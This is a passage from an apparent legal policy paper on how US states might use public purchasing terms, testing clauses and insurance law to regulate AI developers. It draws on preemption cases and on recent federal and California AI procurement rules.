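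The First Circuit went further than the Supreme Court later did, holding that Massachusetts was not acting as a market participant because its conditions applied to activities "not even remotely connected" to companies' dealings with the state. Boston could require contractors to hire residents for projects the city paid for, but the Massachusetts law was more like requiring them to hire Boston residents for all their other projects too. The Supreme Court avoided the wider constitutional questions, and Spiro (2000) stressed in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* how narrow its ruling was. The Court did not decide whether a state could run such a boycott if Congress had passed no sanctions.

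A comparable conflict could arise over AI if a state permanently barred its agencies from dealing with a developer whose model the secretary of commerce had suspended under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The secretary would presumably lift the suspension once the developer had fixed the problem, but the state's ban would remain, giving the developer less reason to cooperate. The Act's purchasing exception does not limit section 8, so the developer could still make a *Crosby* argument.

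### Permission from Congress over Sudan

Several states turned to the same tactic during the mass killings in Darfur and had proposed or passed laws on divestment from Sudan by April 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). By then, a federal judge had held most of Illinois's Sudan law preempted, citing its inflexibility, its geographic reach and its effect on foreign entities. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 110-213* presents the bill that followed as an answer to that ruling.

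The federal *Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* let state and local governments divest from companies involved in Sudan's oil, mining, power or military-equipment sectors, and declared that federal law did not preempt such measures. The Act also covered purchasing, because it counted entering or renewing a contract for goods or services as an investment.

To use this permission, a government had to rely on credible public information, notify the US attorney general within 30 days of adopting a measure, and give each company written notice, a chance to comment and 90 days before the measure applied. A company could avoid the measure by showing that it did no business in the listed sectors. The permission would end 30 days after the president certified that Sudan had met five commitments, such as stopping attacks on civilians.

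These terms addressed much of what the Court had found wrong with the Burma boycott by confining the pressure to particular industries and tying its end to a presidential decision. Even so, in *Statement on Signing the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007*, Bush (2007) objected that the Act "purports to authorize" state action that could interfere with foreign policy, and said he would enforce it consistently with the federal government's exclusive control of foreign relations. The statement did not change the Act, but in it Bush warned states that the administration might still oppose them.

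Evidence that the Act itself changed companies' behavior is hard to find. Siemens and the engineering group ABB announced early in 2007, months before Congress acted, that they would stop or suspend business in Sudan. Investors were pressing them to leave at the time.

For AI, the Sudan Act offers a more detailed model than the one-line purchasing exception in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could let states set their own testing terms if they publish the evidence for those terms and notify suppliers. States would give up some freedom but gain firmer legal ground, and cities and counties would be expressly protected, which they may not be under the FRONTIER Act's wording.

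### Clean fleets around Los Angeles

The South Coast Air Quality Management District controls air pollution in Los Angeles and parts of the surrounding counties. In 2000 it adopted rules for operators of 15 or more vehicles, covering street sweepers, buses, garbage trucks, airport shuttles and other fleets. Operators adding or replacing vehicles generally had to choose ones that used alternative fuels such as natural gas or met strict Californian emission limits. Every rule applied to public bodies, and those for sweepers, garbage trucks and airport vehicles also applied to private companies.

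Engine makers and an association of oil companies sued. The federal Clean Air Act bars states and localities from adopting or enforcing any "standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. The district replied that it had set no standard for manufacturers, since it had only told buyers which of the vehicles already on sale they could choose.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2004, by eight votes to one, in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District*. The Court reasoned that a manufacturer's right to sell an approved vehicle means nothing if customers may not buy it. It accepted that one district's rules would leave plenty of other customers, but if one district could pass such rules, so could every other, and together they would undo the federal scheme. Justice Souter, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to protect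 manufacturers from conflicting design rules, not to stop a polluted region from requiring operators to buy clean engines already on the market.

The Court left open whether rules for governments' own fleets were "internal state purchase decisions" that deserved different treatment. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Maintenance District* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that they were, and that the Clean Air Act did not preempt the rules as applied to state and local bodies. It sent the rest of the case back to the trial court.

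The engine makers had objected that the rules failed the first *Cardinal Towing* question because they aimed at cleaner air, not efficient purchasing. The Ninth Circuit replied that "efficient" does not just mean cheap. A public buyer may pursue policy goals through its purchases, as private buyers do, and the record showed that FedEx and UPS had chosen to introduce less-polluting vehicles for their own reasons. The court also found it irrelevant that a regional body was telling cities and counties how to spend their money.

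The Clean Air Act also helped the district because it gives states the main responsibility for air quality, while the labour statute behind the Wisconsin case displaces much of state labour law. The Ninth Circuit said the market-participant doctrine might therefore vary in scope from one federal statute to another. On that reasoning, an AI statute that described safety as a shared federal and state responsibility would favour state purchasers more than one that announced a single national policy.

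The rules have lasted. A 2010 amendment to South Coast AQMD's *Rule 1193. Clean On-Road Residential and Commercial Refuse Collection Vehicles* (2000) limited the garbage-truck rule to vehicles used "by or for" government agencies, including private hauliers' trucks when they work for a city. South Coast AQMD's *Findings and Decision for a Modified Order for Abatement* (2025) shows that the district was still enforcing its heavy-vehicle rule against San Bernardino County in October 2025.

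The rules also changed what agencies bought. By the time of the 2007 ruling, southern Californian agencies had bought an estimated 6,000 new vehicles since 2000, most running on natural gas, according to a Los Angeles Times figure repeated by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The estimate does not separate the rules' effect from purchases that agencies would have made anyway, or show that manufacturers changed the diesel engines they sold to anyone else. Manufacturers had no need to, because agencies only had to choose among products already on the market and were generally excused where nobody sold a suitable one.

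A later Californian rule covered only a small share of the state's trucks once just its purchasing part survived. The state's Air Resources Board adopted the Advanced Clean Fleets rule in 2023 to move truck fleets to zero-emission vehicles. The board needed a federal waiver to enforce the rule against private fleets, but it withdrew its request in January 2025 because it expected the incoming Trump administration to refuse. It kept the requirements for state and local fleets, which own less than 7 per cent of the state's medium and heavy vehicles, according to *California's Advanced Clean Fleet Regulations Today*, published by the wastewater industry association CWEA. The board later proposed to repeal the requirements for private and federal fleets, the magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

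### Net neutrality through state contracts

In December 2017 the FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content or taking payment to favour some of it. In the same order, the FCC declared that states could not impose such rules. On 22 January 2018, less than three weeks after the FCC published the order, Montana's governor signed an executive order denying new state internet contracts to providers that did not follow net neutrality principles. New York's governor signed a similar order two days later. By the end of April the governors of New Jersey, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Vermont had done the same, with Vermont's the only Republican among the six.

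Montana's terms extended to all of a provider's customers in the state, so a company that supplied a government office also had to treat household traffic equally. A term covering only the state's own connection would have been more closely tied to the purchase. That summer, Verizon slowed the mobile data of a California fire department that was fighting a wildfire and had used up its plan's allowance. Verizon called this a customer-service mistake. A public buyer has a clear commercial reason to insist that its own service keep working in an emergency, but its commercial reason for setting terms on household service is harder to identify.

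In October 2018, five industry groups sued Vermont over its governor's order and a purchasing statute the legislature had added in May. They argued that the FCC had preempted both and that the state was using contracts to regulate. Vermont agreed not to enforce the measures while a larger case over the FCC's repeal was pending. The Vermont suit appears never to have produced a ruling on whether the purchasing terms were valid.

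In the larger case, *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but, by two votes to one, threw out its blanket ban on state rules. The FCC or a provider could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with federal policy. California then enforced a net neutrality law that covered providers whether or not they sold to the state, and the Ninth Circuit declined to block it in 2022.

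The FCC restored its rules in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025, holding that Congress had not given the commission that power over broadband. The ruling makes it harder for the FCC to claim it can override the states on the same subject. The federal government has since used funding instead, through the terms of the broadband grant that California accepted in November 2026.

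The governors' orders may have had very little effect. Comcast, AT&T and Verizon had already said publicly that they would not block or slow lawful traffic, so a contract to that effect would have required little change from them. There seems to be no published total for the contracts at stake in the six states, and no well-documented case of a provider turning down a contract over the terms or altering its network to keep one. The orders' main advantage was speed. A governor could sign one in January, while California's legislature did not pass its law until the end of August and the state could not enforce it until 2021.

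The same sequence could happen with AI. The December 2025 executive order, like the FCC's ban, asserted a federal policy against state rules though no statute displaced them. States that wrote purchasing terms in response would face a weaker federal claim than Massachusetts did over its Burma law, because Congress had passed a statute on Burma. If that claim failed, the purchasing terms would matter less, because the states could regulate developers directly.

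### California's ban on buying from opposing carmakers

California may set its own vehicle emission standards if the federal Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for greenhouse gas and zero-emission standards. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had already agreed with California to keep cutting emissions. In October, General Motors, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota sided with the administration in the litigation that followed.

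In November the state announced that from January 2020 it would buy vehicles only from manufacturers that recognised California's authority to set emission standards and had committed to continued cuts. Between 2016 and 2018 it had spent $134 million on vehicles from four manufacturers that stood to lose its business: $58.6 million on General Motors, $55.8 million on Fiat Chrysler, $10.6 million on Toyota and $9 million on Nissan.

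The ban had little to do with the vehicles themselves. It excluded General Motors' all-electric Chevrolet Bolt but let agencies keep buying petrol-driven pickups from Ford. A separate part of the announcement required agencies to stop buying cars that ran only on petrol or diesel, with exceptions for some public-safety vehicles. That part resembles the Los Angeles fleet rules and would have been much easier to defend.

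No carmaker appears to have challenged the ban in court. A challenger could have cited *Crosby* and the Wisconsin case, and also argued that California was punishing it for the side it took in a lawsuit, a choice the First Amendment protects. California would have answered that it was choosing suppliers committed to lower emissions. That answer is somewhat persuasive for the commitment to cut emissions, but much less so for the demand that a company accept the state's view of a disputed legal question.

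The ban did not quickly change anyone's position. General Motors left the litigation on 23 November 2020, nearly eleven months after the ban began but less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, followed in February 2021. The timing suggests that they were responding to the change of president. General Motors formally recognised California's authority in January 2022, which made it eligible for state contracts again, and Toyota did so that August. The prospect of renewed sales may have encouraged them, but General Motors' support did not last. In 2025 it urged its employees to lobby the Senate against California's plan to phase out new petrol cars.

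### Conflict, connection and leverage

A close link between a contract term and the purchase helped most in court when the term did not conflict with federal policy. Courts upheld the fleet rules for vehicles that public bodies bought for their own work. They struck down the Burma law because it concerned what suppliers did on another continent and because Congress had chosen a different policy toward Burma. A state could apply a similar boycott to companies in Sudan once Congress permitted it.

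But a close link can limit how much a rule changes. When a city buys a street sweeper that runs on natural gas, it gets one cleaner sweeper, and the manufacturer can still sell diesel models to everyone else. A fix to an AI model, by contrast, often reaches all its customers. A well-drafted AI term could therefore probably do more than the fleet rules did, although a developer might instead give the state a separate version with extra safeguards.

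A state's leverage depends on what the supplier would have to give up as well as on the size of the contract. Massachusetts cannot have provided much of Apple's or Philips's revenue, but those companies probably earned even less in Burma, so they could leave that market at little loss. General Motors had more at stake in its dispute with California than in its sales to the state. California had spent about $20 million a year on its vehicles, or roughly 0.013 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue of $147 billion, while the disputed emission standards affected the design and price of cars across California and the states that had adopted its rules. The small sum may also explain why nobody sued, since a court case would have been expensive and damaged the carmakers' goodwill for the sake of very little business.

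An AI developer would make a similar comparison. If it already tests its products, letting independent testers examine one every six months might cost less than losing a state contract. Opening every unreleased model to outsiders would cause more delay and expose more of its secrets, and few states buy enough AI to make that worthwhile. Commercial pressure therefore works best for the product-specific terms that are also the safest in court.

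The Burma law complicates this conclusion because it had the weakest link to the goods the state bought but has the clearest evidence of changing suppliers' behaviour. It was in force for more than two years before a federal judge blocked it in November 1998, and several companies had left Burma by then. A purchasing rule can therefore affect suppliers before a court strikes it down, but a state could not count on this with AI, because a developer with much to lose could ask a court to block the rule before it took effect.

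States could also gain leverage by adopting the same purchasing terms, as cities did during the Burma campaign, because a developer might find many states harder to ignore than one. But courts have treated the possibility that other states will copy a rule as a reason for preemption. The First Circuit observed that if Massachusetts could adopt a Burma law, so could California or Texas, and the U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about the fleet rules. A joint testing standard would therefore give developers a stronger reason to comply, but also a better argument that the states were regulating the industry.

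## State purchasing rules for AI

On 30 March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on the companies that sell AI to California. A recital in the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) calls public procurement one of the most powerful tools governments have "to shape market behavior". If a developer challenged terms based on the order, the recital would be useful evidence that the state was regulating, as the preamble to California's union-speech law was in *Brown*.

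A government that buys AI can set terms at six stages:

1. In the solicitation (the call for bids), it can make bidders disclose their use of AI.
2. Through certification, it can make a bidder attest to its policies before it is eligible to win.
3. In the contract's warranties, the supplier can promise how the product will behave.
4. Through access rights, the agency or its testers can examine the product.
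5. Through notice duties, the supplier can be bound to report incidents and changes by a deadline.
6. Through remedies, the agency can suspend the product, withhold payment or cancel.

California has working rules for the first stage and a plan for the second. The most detailed public terms for the other four come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government.

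### California's rules for suppliers

California's solicitation rules date from February 2025. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) requires bidders to tell the state in writing if they will deliver generative AI, or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. The state may disqualify a bidder that does not. After a disclosure, the agency's chief information officer must assess the risk, and the agency can then add special AI provisions or reject the bid.

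Under these rules, an agency learns that AI is present, but not how well the supplier controls it. The March 2026 order was meant to add that information. It gave the state's general services and technology departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which suppliers would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. The departments could add other subjects, but the order does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which the frontier laws cover. It also does not require anyone to test suppliers' claims.

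Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", which is fair because the departments only make recommendations, the governor decides whether to adopt them, and the certifications "may be" added to contracts where existing purchasing law allows. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to revisit existing contracts.

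#### What the agencies have produced

The 120 days ended on 28 July. *California's AI procurement clock ran out and the RFPs started pouring in* (2026), an article by NationGraph, a company that tracks public purchasing, treats the certification standards as finished. It credits them with raising the number of AI-related solicitations from an average of 2.8 a month to nine in the 30 days to 27 August.

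That is weak evidence. The article names no published standard, and it describes the order as requiring the departments to publish rules, but the order required only recommendations. The buyers it lists include a city housing authority, the Los Angeles building department and the San Diego police, local bodies that the order does not govern. California also had 17 such solicitations in July 2025, eight months before Newsom signed.

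A later AI order from Newsom suggests otherwise. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, lists the guidelines, reports and pilots that came out of his 2023 order on AI, but describes only the instructions in the March order. The certifications had probably not gone beyond recommendations by then, and none appears to be in force now. The March order also made a smaller request, for a toolkit to help departments collect less personal data. CalData's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit* now includes guidance on writing data minimization principles into suppliers' contracts.

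The March order also called for ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This is the legally riskiest part because, like Wisconsin's blacklist, it would exclude a company for past conduct that may be unrelated to what the state is buying. If the court had found a breach of a federal statute with its own penalties, the company could argue that California was adding another penalty.

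#### The next governor

Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027. His successor can rescind the March order without the legislature's approval, or attract less attention by never adopting the recommendations.

Statutes will bind the new governor more firmly. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). His September order told the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for those organisations by 1 May 2027, as the law requires, and to finish a further statutory task by 1 December. The order also asked for advice on going much further, such as by placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers.

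Those verifiers could matter more for purchasing than the March certifications do. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California could no longer order developers to accept outside audits, but its agencies could still ask for a report from an approved verifier when they buy a model, and the state would already have a list of qualified ones.

Connecticut acted by statute from the start, with a 2023 law that only the legislature can repeal. The law required a public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, and barred agencies from putting a new one into service without first assessing its impact, including the risk of unlawful discrimination. Because it places duties on agencies and none directly on suppliers, it is hard to challenge as regulation of developers, but it also affects developers only when an agency needs information for its assessment.

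### The federal buyer's clause

GSA published a draft AI clause in March 2026, revised it in June after industry objected, and issued a final version at the end of September that took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that operates as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The table compares the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the final terms as described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

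| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | Follow "unbiased AI principles", including neutrality on ideology | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing | Government may run its own automated tests | Same |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | 7 days | 7 days, if the change is material |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
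| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the product after a breach | All reasonable costs, for breach of the unbiased AI principles | No more than 25 per cent of the affected order |
| Companies covered besides the main supplier | Any that provide, operate or license the AI system | Subcontractors that handle government data |

A state could copy much of this. The March draft let the government test the system as its own staff used it, at any time and with its own benchmarks, and required the supplier to provide the tools. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. A state would need the same override, since a developer's standard terms might otherwise restrict the tests an agency could run.

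The last row of the table matters most for reaching frontier developers. In June the clause still applied to every developer and operator in the supply chain, even those outside the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Nvidia objected that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. That is sensible for a clause about protecting government records. But a cloud company can run a frontier model on its own servers without passing customers' data to the developer, and the developer might then have no obligations under the clause. A state that cares how the model was built and tested would have to write terms that apply to the developer whether or not it receives customers' data.

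The federal terms could also conflict with state ones. The March draft prohibited an AI system from refusing a request because of its maker's "discretionary policies". California's order, signed the same month, called for suppliers to explain their policies for preventing misuse. A developer could meet both demands by configuring its product differently for each customer, and the draft did not require retraining. But each separate configuration makes it less likely that the terms one government negotiates will change the product other customers get.

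### Umbehr and the Anthropic dispute

A government must respect the First Amendment when it buys AI. The leading case on existing suppliers is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a rubbish haulier lost his contract after criticising a Kansas county. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation much as it protects public employees.

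A contractor must first show that its speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial reason the government ended its contract. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweigh the value of the speech. It may therefore refuse to buy on a supplier's terms, but it usually may not refuse in order to punish the supplier's opinions. The two motives can be hard to separate, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Pentagon) showed in 2026.

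Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave the company until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the dispute also led to an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

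The department could argue that it had rejected a product whose terms did not suit it. Anthropic could reply that the department went further than a dissatisfied customer would, by labeling the company a security risk and barring contractors from using its product in the department's systems. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's broader measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public stance.

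The department won the separate case over its supply chain on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). By two votes to one, the judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic was weighing its options on the day of the ruling (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objected that the decision widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain where they stand (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

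The ruling does not seem to have ended Anthropic's other federal business. On 27 October, GSA expanded its agreement with the company, offering agencies 40 per cent off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

The department's victory gives states little support because it rested on a federal national security statute, and no state has a comparable power over AI suppliers. A state that excluded a developer days after a public quarrel would be in a much weaker position under *Umbehr*, particularly if officials had attacked the company's views. A state can best protect itself by deciding on a testing or use term before any dispute, applying it to every bidder and recording why the agency needs it.

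California's March order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, the departments must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company. Because the order refers to "new" designations, it may not apply to Hegseth's determination, which came 27 days earlier. Such federal exclusions do not bind state agencies anyway, unless a federal grant carries the same condition.

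### What a state contract is worth to a developer

California State University agreed in early 2025 to pay OpenAI about $16.9 million over 18 months for a version of ChatGPT for roughly half a million students and staff. Few state purchases from a frontier developer have such a clear public price. The contract averages about $2.8 million a quarter. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the same quarter in its securities filing.

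| Purchase | Value per quarter | Compared with | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California State University's contract with OpenAI | $2.8 million | OpenAI, $10 billion | 0.03% |
| A contract of the same size with Anthropic | $2.8 million | Anthropic, $17 billion | 0.02% |
| Fifty such contracts with Anthropic | $141 million | Anthropic, $17 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $25 million | Anthropic, $17 billion | 0.15% |

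The last two rows are upper-end illustrations. The fifty states have not bought Claude together, and the Pentagon agreement allowed up to $200 million over two years but did not guarantee that amount. Alphabet and Microsoft earn several times what either company does, so a contract of this size would be an even smaller share of their revenue.

California's ban on buying from General Motors involved an even smaller share of the company's revenue and did not quickly change its position. The Pentagon threatened a larger share of Anthropic's revenue, along with a label that could scare off other customers, but Anthropic still refused to drop two restrictions on use. A developer willing to lose the Pentagon's business over a term it considers important will also be willing to lose a state agency's.

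Most testing terms, however, are not very important to developers. Few companies would give up a customer to avoid tests that resemble their own. The figures support asking for terms that burden developers little and help the state a lot, but they are a poor basis for demanding access to every unreleased model.

### Where extra leverage could come from

Joint purchasing is the most direct way to make a state's business worth more to a developer. California already does this internally. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets up contracts for office AI tools with terms the state has already negotiated, and local governments may buy under them too. States also run cooperative purchasing programmes in which one state negotiates for many. A testing term in one of those contracts would spare a developer fifty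 separate negotiations, which may persuade it more than the combined revenue would. But as the fleet and Burma cases showed, a shared term would also give the developer a better argument that the states were regulating.

States can also buy through federal contracts. GSA's March draft defined the "Government" it protected as any body entitled to buy through GSA under two statutes, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's catalogue. Had GSA kept that definition, a state buying through the catalogue could have claimed the federal testing rights without negotiating its own, but it would also have had to accept any federal terms it disliked.

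Reputation is a second source of leverage. A bank or hospital that sees a developer pass an independent test for a state has a reason to ask for the same report, and a failure would be expensive for the developer. The law firm Pillsbury describes the March order as using "the power of the buyer" and expects California's terms to influence suppliers' policies nationally. Such influence seems plausible for published test results, but much less so for certifications in which a company describes its own safeguards, since the large developers already publish such descriptions under SB 53.

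The third source is the product itself, since a repair to a shared model reaches every customer. Contract terms can prevent this. GSA's March draft treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government property, and barred suppliers from using government data to improve a product for other customers. Together, those provisions could have stopped a developer from using the results of a federal test to fix its ordinary product. A state that wants its contracts to benefit other customers should give the developer permission to use test results everywhere.

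### How agencies really acquire AI

These rules assume that an agency issues a solicitation, compares bids and signs a contract, but agencies often acquire AI in other ways. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 18 city employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that AI often enters city government outside the conventional purchasing process. It can come as a small purchase that needs no competitive bidding, as a free tool, or as a new feature in software the city already has. The sample is too small to show how common each route is, and it covers only cities, but state agencies can acquire AI in the same ways.

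California's rules make two of those routes easy. Departments can obtain generative AI through existing cloud contracts, according to the California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert*. Under the statewide office-tool contracts, a department that rates its own use as low-risk keeps the assessment on file, and only moderate and high-risk uses go to the technology department for review. Local governments, and state bodies outside the governor's direct authority, are encouraged but not required to assess the risk.

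There is good reason to doubt those self-assessments. California agencies must report their high-risk automated decision systems every year. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including systems they had failed to report the year before (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector, but that defence fails if agencies do not recognise which of their systems are risky.

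Low prices weaken a state's leverage as a buyer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, and California announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM for AI tools and training in its schools and colleges at no cost to the state. An agency that gets a product for free has no payment to withhold, and it may never hold a competitive bid in which it could set terms. A purchasing rule should therefore apply when an agency starts to use a model, whether or not it pays.

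Some review happens after acquisition. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* requires staff to first test any proposed generative AI system in an isolated environment and evaluate it for bias. This checks whether the tool suits the prison system, but it will rarely uncover a dangerous capability in the underlying model, because the department has neither the expertise nor a reason to look for one.

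### A testing clause

For a benefits agency that wants a general-purpose model, with independent tests every six months and prompt incident reports, the terms could read as follows:

> 1. This clause covers every AI model the Agency uses under this contract, including any replacement, whoever developed it.
> 2. Before the Agency first uses a covered model, and every six months afterwards, a tester with no financial interest in the Supplier or the developer will examine it. The tester will look for ways around the model's safeguards, for leaks of the Agency's data, and for capabilities that would let a user of the Agency's service cause serious harm.
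> 3. The Supplier will ensure that the tester has the access it needs. The developer may use the results to improve any of its products.
> 4. The Supplier will notify the Agency within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident involving a covered model, including an incident at another customer if the same fault could affect the Agency.
> 5. If a model fails a test or the Supplier breaches this clause, the Agency may suspend use, withhold payment or end the contract. The Supplier may offer the model again once it passes.

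Paragraph 1 covers resellers and unannounced upgrades. GSA's March draft offers one way to handle the upgrades. Under it, suppliers would make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new version, and 15 with a minor one, before withdrawing the old version. A tester could examine the replacement in that time.

The search for serious harms is the part of paragraph 2 most open to challenge under the market-participant test. It refers to users of the agency's own service because, without that link, a court could easily see the search as a public-safety rule.

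The 72-hour duty can cover more incidents than the state frontier laws do, because the parties can define a serious incident however they like. Their definition could include any theft of the weights of the model the agency relies on, even if SB 53 doesn't cover the theft because nobody was hurt. Anyone who has the weights could use them to look for weaknesses in the agency's system.

Paragraph 3 is the hardest to enforce. A small software company that builds a benefits chatbot on a frontier model may have no power to make the developer cooperate. The tester can still find many ways around the safeguards through the ordinary interface that the agency uses, if the developer's terms of service permit it. But a thorough test of dangerous capabilities requires more access, possibly to a version with the safeguards switched off. The state would need an agreement with the developer to get that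 access, and it is more likely to reach one through a statewide contract than through a single agency's purchase.

### Would agencies lose good products?

The main objection to terms like these is that they will drive away the best suppliers and leave agencies with worse software. Some evidence supports this. The Pentagon lost access to Claude over a contract term, although in that case the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw its clause. Even after the final version appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, warned that parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public market (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

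GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and relaxed the terms on ideological content and on how far the clause extended down the supply chain. The June draft had already added a cap on liability for the cost of removing a product, protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But GSA kept the government's right to run its own tests in every version, and strengthened its right to suspend a product. Testing does not seem to have been suppliers' main concern. It is too early to know whether any of them will stop bidding, and they have more reason to tolerate a demand from the federal government than from Connecticut.

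Testing costs would most burden small companies that resell a large developer's model. A state could avoid much of that cost by paying for one test of each model and letting every agency and supplier rely on the report. It could also allow waivers for essential purchases, as Massachusetts did even in its Burma boycott. AI waivers should be public and expire, because an agency that has trouble recognising high-risk systems will also be too quick to call purchases essential.

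An agency that needs a specialised tool would still have to get a waiver or do without if the only supplier did not meet the state's rules. If official tools became too scarce or slow to arrive, employees could turn to free chatbots on their own accounts. The state would have no contract for those chatbots, so it could only tell its staff what they may use.

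## State insurance regulation

Unlike purchase contracts, state insurance rules could affect companies that never sell to a state agency, because those companies and their customers may need liability insurance, and states supervise the insurers that sell it. Congress has also given state insurance law unusual protection from preemption. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law does not override a state law regulating insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance.

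An AI preemption statute that did not mention insurance would leave state insurance law in force. But a rule about how companies build AI is not insurance law just because the state applies it through an insurer.

### Why states regulate insurance

In 1869 the Supreme Court said that issuing an insurance policy "is not a transaction of commerce". For the next 75 years, according to a later Justice Department brief, lawyers often assumed that federal law did not apply to insurers. The states regulated and taxed them instead.

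Federal prosecutors challenged that assumption when they indicted the South-Eastern Underwriters Association for fixing premiums and boycotting anyone who would not join. Its members, nearly 200 companies, controlled 90 per cent of the fire cover that shareholder-owned insurers sold in six southern states. Thirty-five states asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule for the insurers, but in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944) it ruled against the companies, four to three. The business crossed state lines at almost every step, and only 18 of the companies had head offices in the six states.

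The decision caused "significant apprehension" about whether states could continue to regulate insurance and tax premiums, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act nine months later. The act, codified in the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), provides that Congress's silence does not prevent states from regulating insurance. It also forbids courts to read an act of Congress to "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance".

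The provision on silence removes the dormant Commerce Clause as an obstacle. South Carolina taxed out-of-state insurers 3 per cent of their premiums but had no similar tax on local ones. In *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946) the Supreme Court upheld the tax because Congress had authorised it. A developer could not use a16z's Commerce Clause argument against a genuine insurance law, but it could still rely on other parts of the Constitution. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), for example, the Court held that the Equal Protection Clause does not let a state tax out-of-state insurers more heavily just to promote its own.

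The McCarran-Ferguson Act also limits the FTC, whose governing statute applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. The FTC's proposed policy on the accuracy of AI answers could therefore hardly displace a state rule on bias in insurers' pricing models.

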